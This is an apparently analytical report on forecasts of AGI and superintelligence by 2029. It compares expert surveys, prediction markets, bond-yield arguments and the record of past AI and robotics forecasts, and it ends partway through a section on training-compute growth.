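The panel last updated its AGI date in May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and the fluid-flow proof, both of which came in September. Wave 9, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy. Wave 10, which ended on 7 July, covered benefits such as longer lives and economic growth. If the September events changed experts' minds as much as the year of ChatGPT did, the panel's next AGI date could be much earlier.

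In Wave 10, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030. That is more than double the recent rate, but it seems low for a world that has had something close to superintelligence for twenty years. Either the experts don't think of rapid progress as superintelligence, or they expect the technology to spread through the economy slowly.

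### The dispute over "rapid progress by 2030"

LEAP's best-known figure about the near future is 23%, which the institute described incorrectly for a time. In its first waves, LEAP gave panellists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and finishes years of research in days or weeks. This is the closest the panel has come to forecasting superintelligence around 2029. When the institute launched LEAP in November 2025, it said that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

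The Forecasting Research Institute had asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI, so their answers were not probabilities that the scenarios would happen. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, pointed out this difference, and the blogger titotal then published a detailed explanation of the error. According to comments under the launch post, the institute revised both the post and the report. The corrected statement is that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

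An average forecast that 23% of the panel will choose the "rapid" scenario is compatible with any chance from zero to 46% that at least half the panel will choose it. One expert might be certain that 23% will choose "rapid" and the rest something slower, and so see no chance that at least half will choose it. Another might see a 46% chance that half the panel chooses "rapid" and a 54% chance that nobody does, which also averages to 23%.

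Panellists in 2030 will also choose the description that fits best, whether or not every part of it has come true. Some could pick "rapid" because AI has sped up research enormously, even if it still can't write a great novel. The figure is therefore weak evidence about the chance of superintelligence, and multiplying it by other figures as though it were a probability would be a mistake.

The AGI question in Wave 8 also depends on a future vote, but it doesn't have this problem. The institute asked the experts for the probability that more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists, and they answered with a probability.

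### How the choice of respondents changes the result

In all three AI Impacts surveys, researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) significantly sooner than those with one from North America. A survey that drew more of its sample from Asian universities would probably have produced an earlier date.

A person's employer seems to matter more. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the staff of Anthropic, which published the study, with American adults. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. Over half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, but only 5% of American workers expected this for their own jobs.

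Knowledge could explain some of this gap, because Anthropic's staff use the newest models every day and see some before release. Their work is also unusual, in that AI is better at programming than at most other jobs, so a programmer and a nurse could both be right about their own work. People who join an AI company probably expected fast progress already, and many of them gain financially if it comes.

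Academics have been more sceptical, at least about the methods. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them from universities. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question didn't mention a date, though people often cite the result as evidence against early ones. A respondent could think that current methods will fail and still expect somebody to find better ones by 2029. It is also unclear how many of the techniques behind the models of late 2026 would count as the "current approaches" of early 2025.

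In LEAP, superforecasters, most of whom do not work on AI, gave a median date for AGI three years earlier than the experts did, so expertise in AI does not by itself explain who expects AGI soon. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), found that most forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI laboratories were predicting. The widest gap in expectations is between people inside those laboratories and nearly everyone else, including most other specialists.

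## What do prediction markets and forecasting sites say?

In early December 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 15 April 2030, which implies a chance of just under 50% by the end of 2029. In April, traders on the betting exchange Kalshi gave OpenAI a 44% chance of announcing AGI before 2030. Both figures are far above the roughly 2% that the LEAP experts' dates imply, but both concern events well short of superintelligence.

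### How a price or a crowd forecast becomes a probability

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. A "Yes" share in Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* pays $1 if OpenAI makes the announcement in time and nothing otherwise, so a price of 14 cents corresponds to a 14% chance. A trader who believes the chance is 20% expects to gain six cents on each share, and when such traders buy, they push the price up.

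Metaculus members submit probabilities instead of trading at prices, and the site combines these into one forecast that gives recent entries more weight. It scores members on accuracy to encourage them to keep their forecasts up to date, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. When a question asks for a date, each member spreads probability over future years, and the site shows the dates by which the combined forecast reaches 25%, 50% and 75%.

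### Metaculus' two AGI questions

Metaculus has a weak AGI question, about the first "weakly general" AI, and a strong one, about the first "general" AI. Metaculus (2023) describes the weak test. Manifold, a play-money betting site, has a copy of the strong question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which repeats the strong test. Each test requires one unified system to do all the tasks it lists.

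| Skill | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a text Turing test at the level of the Loebner silver prize, from a discontinued chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who try to expose it |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on a test of ambiguous sentences, and beat three-quarters of students on SAT mathematics | Average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject |
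| Other software skill | Learn the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Robotics | None | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |

The strong question can resolve through a demonstration, a credible statement from the developer, or a majority vote of a three-person committee, so a company could settle it without showing anyone a finished model car.

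Current models can already achieve the required exam scores, so the forecasts depend heavily on the more unusual requirements. In March 2025, a trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and the single-system rule. The weak question could stay open for years just because nobody tests a leading model on the game.

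The forecasts for both questions have moved a lot:

| Date of reading | Weak question: median (25% and 75% dates) | Strong question: median (25% and 75% dates) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | September 2027 (April 2026, May 2031) | – |
| February 2026 | – | 2033 (25% by 2029) |
| June 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026, March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029, June 2041) |
| Between late July and late October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026, November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028, October 2036) |
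| Early December 2026 | – | April 2030 |

The February figures come from 80,000 Hours, the June figures from Metaculus, and the December figure from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which has about 1,900 forecasters. A straight line between the 25% and 50% dates puts the strong question's chance of resolving by the end of 2029 at about 30% in June and 42% in the next Metaculus reading. The December median falls only three and a half months after that deadline, which suggests a chance of about 47%. The weak question's chance of resolving by the end of 2029 is slightly over 75%.

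The strong median shifted earlier by almost three years between June and December, a period that included the release of GPT-6 Astra and the fluid-flow proof. In the year to February 2026, it had shifted later by two years. Any single month's figure deserves limited weight because the forecast has swung so much in both directions.

Forecasters also give very different odds for tests that people loosely call "human-level". In September 2025, Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) showed an 85% chance that a machine would win Kurzweil's bet with Kapor. On a related question, forecasters gave a 12% chance that before 2030 an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, given a single instruction. The business task is closer to the long, open-ended office work on which today's models still fall short.

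### From AGI to superintelligence

Metaculus also has a question about the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021). Superintelligence here means an AI that can match or beat the best humans at any task people could do in 2021, including physical tasks, either by itself or through machines it designs. The median forecast was 32.6 months in October 2025. In a reading taken between July and October 2026, it was 28.1 months, with a 25% chance of less than 8.5 months and a 25% chance of more than 117.

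Adding the two medians puts superintelligence in early January 2030, just after the deadline. Because both forecasts are very uncertain, this doesn't mean the chance by the end of 2029 is nearly half. A better method is to split the forecast for weak AGI into four equally likely periods and estimate, for each, the chance that superintelligence follows by the end of 2029. The figures in the last column below are interpolated on a logarithmic scale between the published points for the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence.

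| Weak AGI arrives | Chance | Typical time left before 2030 | Chance that superintelligence follows in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 23 September 2026 | 25% | 37 months, counting from now | 55% |
| By 3 September 2027 | 25% | 33 months | 53% |
| By 1 November 2029 | 25% | 15 months | 37% |
| Later | 25% | Almost none | About 0% |

The last column averages 36%. The top row is doubtful because September 2026 has passed and nobody has declared that a system meets the test. Leaving that row out gives 30%. Starting from the strong question's dates instead gives about 18%, which is probably too low because the gap should be shorter when it starts from a more capable system.

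All three results rest on the assumption that the length of the gap does not depend on when AGI arrives. The questions also drew different groups of forecasters, with about 1,800 answering the weak AGI question but only 357 answering the one about the gap. In July 2025, Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) showed a 12% chance that the gap would exceed 600 months, or fifty years.

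The forecasts are also inconsistent with each other. In the same reading, the strong question's median was November 2030, so the medians put superintelligence ten months before a system that can build a model car. A commenter on *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice?* noticed a larger inconsistency years ago, when the weak and strong dates were 11 years apart and the expected gap to superintelligence was about ten months. A reply said others had already pointed this out at least twice. The 18% to 36% range is therefore calculated from Metaculus' numbers, and few of the site's members may hold that view.

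### What the betting markets pay for

Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* lists a Kalshi market that pays out if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI. In April 2026, the market's prices implied a 15% chance of this happening before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Polymarket's contract relies mainly on OpenAI too, but a consensus of credible news reports can also settle it.

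These contracts would pay nothing if Anthropic or Google built AGI first, or if OpenAI built it without announcing it, but they would pay in full if OpenAI announced AGI on a loose definition. *Forecasting AGI*, a comparison of several such markets, warns that a company might make the announcement as marketing, so the price probably overstates the chance of real AGI. Such an announcement is plausible, since Jensen Huang has already declared AGI without defining it.

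*AGI When?*, the largest AGI market on the play-money site Manifold, had about 1,100 traders in May 2026 and an expected year of 2046 for a machine to pass a demanding Turing test. One of the tests it suggests is the one in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, which Metaculus forecasters gave a machine an 85% chance of passing before 2030. Part of the difference is that 2046 is an average, which bets on very late dates can pull far beyond the median. Even so, forecasts for nearly the same test should not be this far apart.

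Smaller markets are even less informative. Manifold's *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?* has careful criteria, including expert performance in at least five fields. Its price was 50%, but only ten people had traded in it, for a total of 291 units of play money. The copy of Metaculus' strong question had 23 traders and an expected year of 2036.

### Why the odds can stay wrong

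Real-money traders have little reason to correct a mistaken price on a distant event. In April 2026, someone who thought the chance of an OpenAI announcement before 2030 was 40%, not 44%, could buy "No" at 56 cents. By that estimate, the contract would pay 60 cents on average, a gain of 7% over almost four years, or less than 2% a year. Two-year US government debt yielded 4.86% in early December. At that yield, and ignoring fees, "No" beats bonds only for someone who puts the chance below about 33%, and "Yes" only for someone who puts it above about 52%. The price could therefore stay at 44 cents if traders put the chance anywhere in between. An exchange can narrow this range by paying interest on open bets, as Kalshi began to do in 2024.

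Traders prefer bets that settle soon. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that bets on OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million in a week when that market was popular.

Some people with strong views also expect to have no use for the winnings. A commenter under a forum post about *AI 2027* offered to bet up to $10,000 against early AGI, but admitted that the offer would not appeal to anyone certain that doom or utopia would soon follow. If such people stay out, market prices will understate the probability of early AGI.

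Loose criteria also create a risk that traders may be betting on how someone will interpret the rules. The creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, leaving traders to discuss how to settle the market. One trader posted a study in which people chatting with GPT-4.5 picked it as the human 73% of the time, which would already have been enough to pass a Turing test by some definitions.

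Metaculus avoids the problem of locked-up money, but its members choose which questions to answer, and 80,000 Hours suspects that those who answer its AGI questions are unusually interested in AI. Other groups have used the same definition and reached very different dates. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a forecasting team that follows AI more closely, gave about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT's launch between the two forecasts explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

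### The robot questions

In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030. The question had 112 forecasters, far fewer than the AGI questions.

This is the most encouraging forecast for home robots, but it concerns only whether someone can buy one. A single model on sale would satisfy the question even if only a few thousand units were in use, whereas putting robots in one in ten American households would take about 13 million. A robot could also learn a task from video and still do it slowly or badly. Forecasters noted, among other factors, that many robots already cost less than $20,000, that complex tasks still need a remote operator, and that the question's criteria leave room for interpretation.

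Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers* covers a possible effect of robots that is easier to measure, comparing US employment in these jobs in 2030 and 2035 with 2025. One of its 35 forecasters argued that humanoids and four-legged robots are not ready for mass deployment, which would support employment in 2030. Another expected rental to make robots affordable, which would reduce employment by 2035. Employment is a noisy measure because a recession could cut these jobs without any robots, but a company announcement can't settle the question.

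In spring 2025, traders on Manifold gave a 60% chance that AGI would arrive before manufacturers had built a million humanoid robots.

### Would interest rates already be higher?

The bond market is vastly larger than any prediction market, and three economists, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, argued in January 2023 that it can serve as a forecast of AI. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have none. Either belief should make lenders demand a higher real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. In a standard simple model, the real rate is roughly

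real rate = impatience + expected growth + yearly chance of extinction.

Each extra percentage point of expected growth therefore adds about one point to the real rate. Suppose investors see an even chance that growth will jump from 3% to 30% a year at the start of 2030. Expected growth is then 13.5 points higher for seven of the next ten years, which should add more than nine points to the ten-year real rate. Rates were low at the time, so the economists concluded that investors did not expect anything like this soon.

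The ten-year US real interest rate rose from about 1.3% in January 2023 to 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). That is still far too low to suggest that investors are confident of explosive growth, but it could fit milder expectations. Metaculus forecasters expect the world economy to be growing by about 7.4% a year five years after AGI, although only 35 people answered that question. In this model, a 50% chance of such growth from 2030 would raise real rates by about 1.5 percentage points, which is close to the actual rise.

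The match may be a coincidence, because rates can rise for other reasons. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found that most of the increase in ten-year yields between February and September 2026 was in real rates, which rules out expected inflation as the main cause. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported that real borrowing costs in major economies had reached their highest in more than a decade as governments and AI companies sold more bonds. Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher* also attributes higher yields to technology companies' borrowing. A company can expect a good return from borrowing to build data centres without expecting superintelligence.

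Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, attributes high long-term yields to government debt instead. He argues that if AI investment were holding yields up, they should have fallen when AI shares dropped sharply in early November, but they barely moved. But on 15 October, ten-year yields did fall during an AI scare, by 0.09 points to 5.10%, despite two high inflation reports (Yardeni, 2026, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*). A few days of trading can't show which explanation is right, and neither episode directly tests whether investors expect transformative AI.

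A weakness of the theory is that it assumes people expect to share in the growth. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, and so might investors who think wealth will matter more once wages fall. Their saving would push real interest rates down, so rates could stay moderate even if many people expected AGI by 2029.

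## How accurate have forecasts of AI and robots been?

Since 2021, most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics and programming, in some cases by decades. The heads of AI companies and *AI 2027* have overestimated its progress, though usually by less. Forecasts about driverless cars and other physical technology have more often been too optimistic. Nobody can score a forecast of superintelligence yet. The one survey that compared people who expect human-level AI soon with people who expect it later found that the first group was no better at predicting AI's test scores.

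### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, from pandemics to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to resolve. Three of them were about benchmarks, or standard tests of AI ability: MATH, which uses competition problems; MMLU, which uses multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level; and QuALITY, which asks questions about long passages of text. A fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

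AI beat expectations on all four. The table gives the chance that each group had assigned to the result that AI achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters made one large mistake, about how fast language models would improve. It affected all four forecasts because better language models raise scores on every test of this kind. Their answers would put the chance of all four results at about one in 32,000, but only if the results were independent.

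Forecasters also underestimated AI's progress on the MATH benchmark. In 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned Hypermind, a forecasting site, to predict the top MATH score in June 2022. The forecast was 12.7% and the result was 50.3%, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). Nearly all of the gain came from one model, Minerva, which raised the record from 7% to 50%. At about the same time, superforecasters in the tournament's first round gave a 5% chance that the record would exceed 55% in 2024, but it reached 69.6% by June 2023. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the second round, when the AI experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80%.

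Metaculus forecasters did better. Steinhardt ranked them about level with himself, ahead of the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and Hypermind, in that order. He was grading himself, and he compared the tournament's forecasts for 2024 with Metaculus' latest estimate instead of a result, because 2024 had not yet arrived. But Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, found no overall bias in a set of Metaculus forecasts about AI. It checked where each result fell within the range that forecasters had predicted. If forecasters were always too cautious, the results would have clustered at the fast end, but they were spread fairly evenly.

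Across all 38 tournament questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, because superforecasters did worse on AI but better on other subjects. Individuals in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a lot, but even the median did not beat the rule. Many questions concerned things that change slowly, which favored the rule, but its accuracy is still a reason to take trend lines seriously when the experts' intuitions point to a slowdown.

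### Mathematics in autumn 2026

LEAP's mathematics forecasts were still much too cautious, although the experts made them three years after the tournament and knew about ChatGPT and the first Olympiad gold. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. Mathematicians had solved only one of these seven problems since the $1 million prize for each was announced in 2000. The median expert gave a 20% chance by 2030, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports a median of 60% by 2040. Only 23% of the experts expected AI to solve essentially all of FrontierMath by the end of 2030.

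The survey closed on 15 September 2025. Less than a year later, OpenAI's fluid-flow proof settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题！奥特曼两夜没睡，却不领100万奖金* (凤凰网, 2026) describes how this happened. OpenAI began training the model on 28 August 2026 and soon set large groups of copies to work on the unsolved prize problems. One group of about 100 solved a simpler related fluid problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved all the copies to Navier–Stokes, and on 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, roughly 10,000 of them had proved that a fluid starting at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can develop a point of infinite speed in a finite time. Altman put the cost at around $10 million. Forecasters could not have predicted this result from the scores of the models on sale in August alone.

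According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a second prize problem was solved on 20 November, when Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

Events with a 20% chance should happen about one time in five, so the first proof alone does not show that the LEAP forecast was bad. The timing is stronger evidence. If the chance was the same every year, 20% by the end of 2030 works out at about 4% a year, but AI solved one problem within the first year and a second two months after that. Progress on FrontierMath was also faster than forecast, with a top score of 94% by September 2026.

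Other groups did worse. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem of this rank. AI solved one 21 months later. In June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035. That question had only 17 forecasters and is stricter than LEAP's, because the AI must work independently and a journal must publish the proof.

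Expertise in the subject did not help forecasters much either. The Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt bet in 2025 that AI would not soon write a paper worthy of a top mathematics journal, and conceded in 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who correctly forecast AI's progress in mathematics, in a July 2025 prediction that Marcus called "pure fantasy".

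Programming forecasts had a similar problem, though the evidence is thinner. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the top score on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost immediately, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a commenter noted that earlier models had already solved three between them. The progress expected over five years amounted to about three more problems, so a little luck could account for much of the forecasting error.

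### People who expected fast progress

The AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI, runs a yearly forecasting survey that attracts a very different group. Of the 421 people who made forecasts for 2025, half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI, the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*) jointly scored their answers.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
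|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

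The forecasters were about right on two benchmarks, too low on two and slightly too high on one. Some of them also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained the result, but on revenue only 58% did.

Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. These forecasters underestimated how much customers would pay for AI even though they had unusually high hopes for it. They also expected the public to worry about AI more than it did.

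In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the measurable quantities in their scenario, *AI 2027*, had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, new data had raised their estimate to about 75%. In the scenario, AI moves from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, that period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, counted from the scenario's publication in April 2025, it would run from roughly August 2027 to December 2028. Both ranges end before 2030, but they hold only if the rest of the scenario is off by the same proportion as the part that has already happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would push the dates later.

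### Todd's scoring of October 2026

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the LEAP panel, made the widest comparison of these groups in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which reviews 18 months of forecasts. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. He judged company leaders slightly too optimistic, and says that reading each of their six-month predictions as six to 18 months would have given good forecasts.

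Todd was himself more bullish than most of the panel and still missed badly on mathematics. He forecast 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a score AI had passed by the end of 2025, and he gave only a 7% chance of a Millennium Prize solution by December 2027. He blames two errors:

- AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he did not know whether the faster pace would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued.
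- He read low scores on a linear scale. Early in a benchmark's life, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both double the number of problems solved. Someone who expects two more points each year will be far too low.

Revenue again grew faster than forecasters expected. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, which overall predicted faster progress than has occurred, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

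Forecasts of AI's wider effects were more accurate. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Most also expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and there has been none.

Todd's favourable view of company leaders fits poorly with Musk's missed dates and with AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September 2026, this anonymous website had judged five prominent predictions and found only one correct, the 2025 Olympiad gold. The misses included Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's expectation that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. The website picks the most publicised predictions, which are likely to be the boldest, and counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, whereas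 Todd gives credit for being nearly right. His ranking was also informal, and he had a view to defend, having argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility.

Well-known sceptics have made large errors too. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked the claims of Zitron, a technology critic. Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024, but its revenue rose 22% in 2025. Luu had earlier reviewed predictions by futurists, including Kurzweil, and found them generally wrong in both their results and their reasoning.

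### Forecasts about the physical world

The same tournament participants who underestimated language models overestimated green technology. For 2024, superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts, who had been closer on AI, were further off than the superforecasters on both questions.

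Driverless cars have a longer history of missed dates. Ford promised in 2016 to have cars without steering wheels in ride-hailing services by 2021, then closed its driverless-car venture in 2022. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who called Musk's humanoid forecast a hallucination, thought the whole industry was far too optimistic. On 1 January 2018, he published a list of dated predictions about driverless cars, AI, robots and space travel, and he has reviewed it every January since. In most of them, he predicts that something will not happen before a given year.

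Brooks was much closer than the carmakers, but he was too pessimistic about one important step. He didn't expect a driverless taxi service to take passengers between any two points within part of a major American city before 2032. Waymo opened one to the general public in San Francisco in June 2024, about eight years earlier. Brooks has rightly stressed that remote staff still help such cars when they get stuck, but passengers already have the service he described.

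He predicted that AI's next big idea after deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, would appear between 2023 and 2027. He later said this idea was the large language models that took off in 2023. He guessed the timing well, although language models are themselves a form of deep learning.

His main robot predictions are still open. In 2018, he expected a laboratory robot that could get around almost any American home, with its stairs and clutter, no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030, and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. He expected dexterous robot hands to become generally available between 2030 and 2040. In his January 2026 update, he added that the hands of robots in real use would remain far worse than human hands beyond 2036. If he is even roughly right, general-purpose robots will be in fewer than one in ten homes by 2029.

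Brooks's record only partly supports that view. A prediction that something will not happen before a certain year is easy to get right, because any delay past that year makes it correct. Brooks has shown that he can recognise hype, but his worst miss so far was on driverless taxis, a kind of machine that improves along with AI.

AI's capability can also grow faster than its use. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a LEAP panellist compares driverless cars to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He expects them to take over nearly all rides eventually, but operators have to get approval city by city. A model that proves a theorem needs no such approval, and its maker can run 10,000 copies the same day.

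### Do accurate test forecasts help with superintelligence?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, partly to learn whose long-range forecasts deserve more weight. That works only if skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting, and the evidence so far is discouraging. In the 2022 tournament, the most accurate quarter of participants had similar views about catastrophic risks by 2100 to the least accurate quarter. However, that test concerned risks rather than dates for AGI, and it used only 38 questions.

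In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and people who expected it later got nearly the same average score for their forecasts on the five benchmarks. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Epoch AI's explanation is that two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about what those scores mean. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for much later dates, differ largely on this point. RE-Bench, for example, gives an AI a tidy problem with quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. An AI could therefore beat the experts on the test and still be unable to do their jobs.

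Correcting the experts' dates for their past errors gives different answers depending on which errors one uses. AI Impacts' respondents expected a major mathematical proof to take about 29 years, and it took less than two, so it came about 17 times as fast as they had forecast. LEAP's median date for AGI was 2050, which was 24 years away when the panel gave it. Dividing those 24 years by 17 would move the date to late 2027. A correction based on the forecasts of economic growth and employment would leave it at 2050, because those forecasts were about right.

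A modest correction is easier to defend, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI on work that computers can check, and a superintelligence would need to do much of that work. The chance of AGI by 2029 is therefore probably higher than the 2% that LEAP's dates imply. The record gives no similar reason to expect robots sooner than forecast.

The tournament's one long-range AGI question that will eventually be scored is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%.

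## How far will growth in computing power carry AI by 2029?

In the 2022 tournament, a rule that extended the current trend did as well as the experts. AI forecasters most often extend the trend in the computing power used to train the largest models, which has grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, the largest training run at the end of 2029 would be over a thousand times the size of the largest known run of 2025, but limits on chips and money make an increase of a few hundredfold more likely. A second trend, in the length of software tasks that AI can finish, suggests that AI could by then do jobs that would take a skilled person between several weeks and many years, but neither trend shows when superintelligence would arrive.

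### Why forecasters track computing power

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (the word fragments in its training data). Chinchilla, which DeepMind described in 2022, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6 × 10²³ operations.

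Forecasters care about this number because of scaling laws, which link it to performance. DeepMind's researchers fitted the following one to over 400 models:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. No model can get below 1.69, because language is partly unpredictable. If a developer splits its compute sensibly between a bigger model and more data, ten times as much compute removes about 30% of the loss above 1.69, and a hundred times as much removes about half. Each further improvement requires multiplying the compute again.

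Scaling laws predict a model's loss but not when it will be able to manage a project, so forecasters look at test scores for that. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for other models. Growth in training compute did not speed up to match, so new training methods must explain much of the difference. Those methods reward a model for correct answers, which works best when a computer can check them. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

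Better algorithms also let developers reach the same performance with fewer operations. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI researchers estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Forecasters multiply this gain by the growth in actual computing to get "effective compute". If computing grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows 14-fold. Over three years, computing alone would grow 125-fold and effective compute about 2,700-fold. The study's range for the halving time was five to 14 months, so effective compute could grow anywhere from nine to 26 times a year.

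### Projecting the largest training run

Epoch AI gave these growth rates in November 2026:

| Quantity | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train the leading language models | 5 times |
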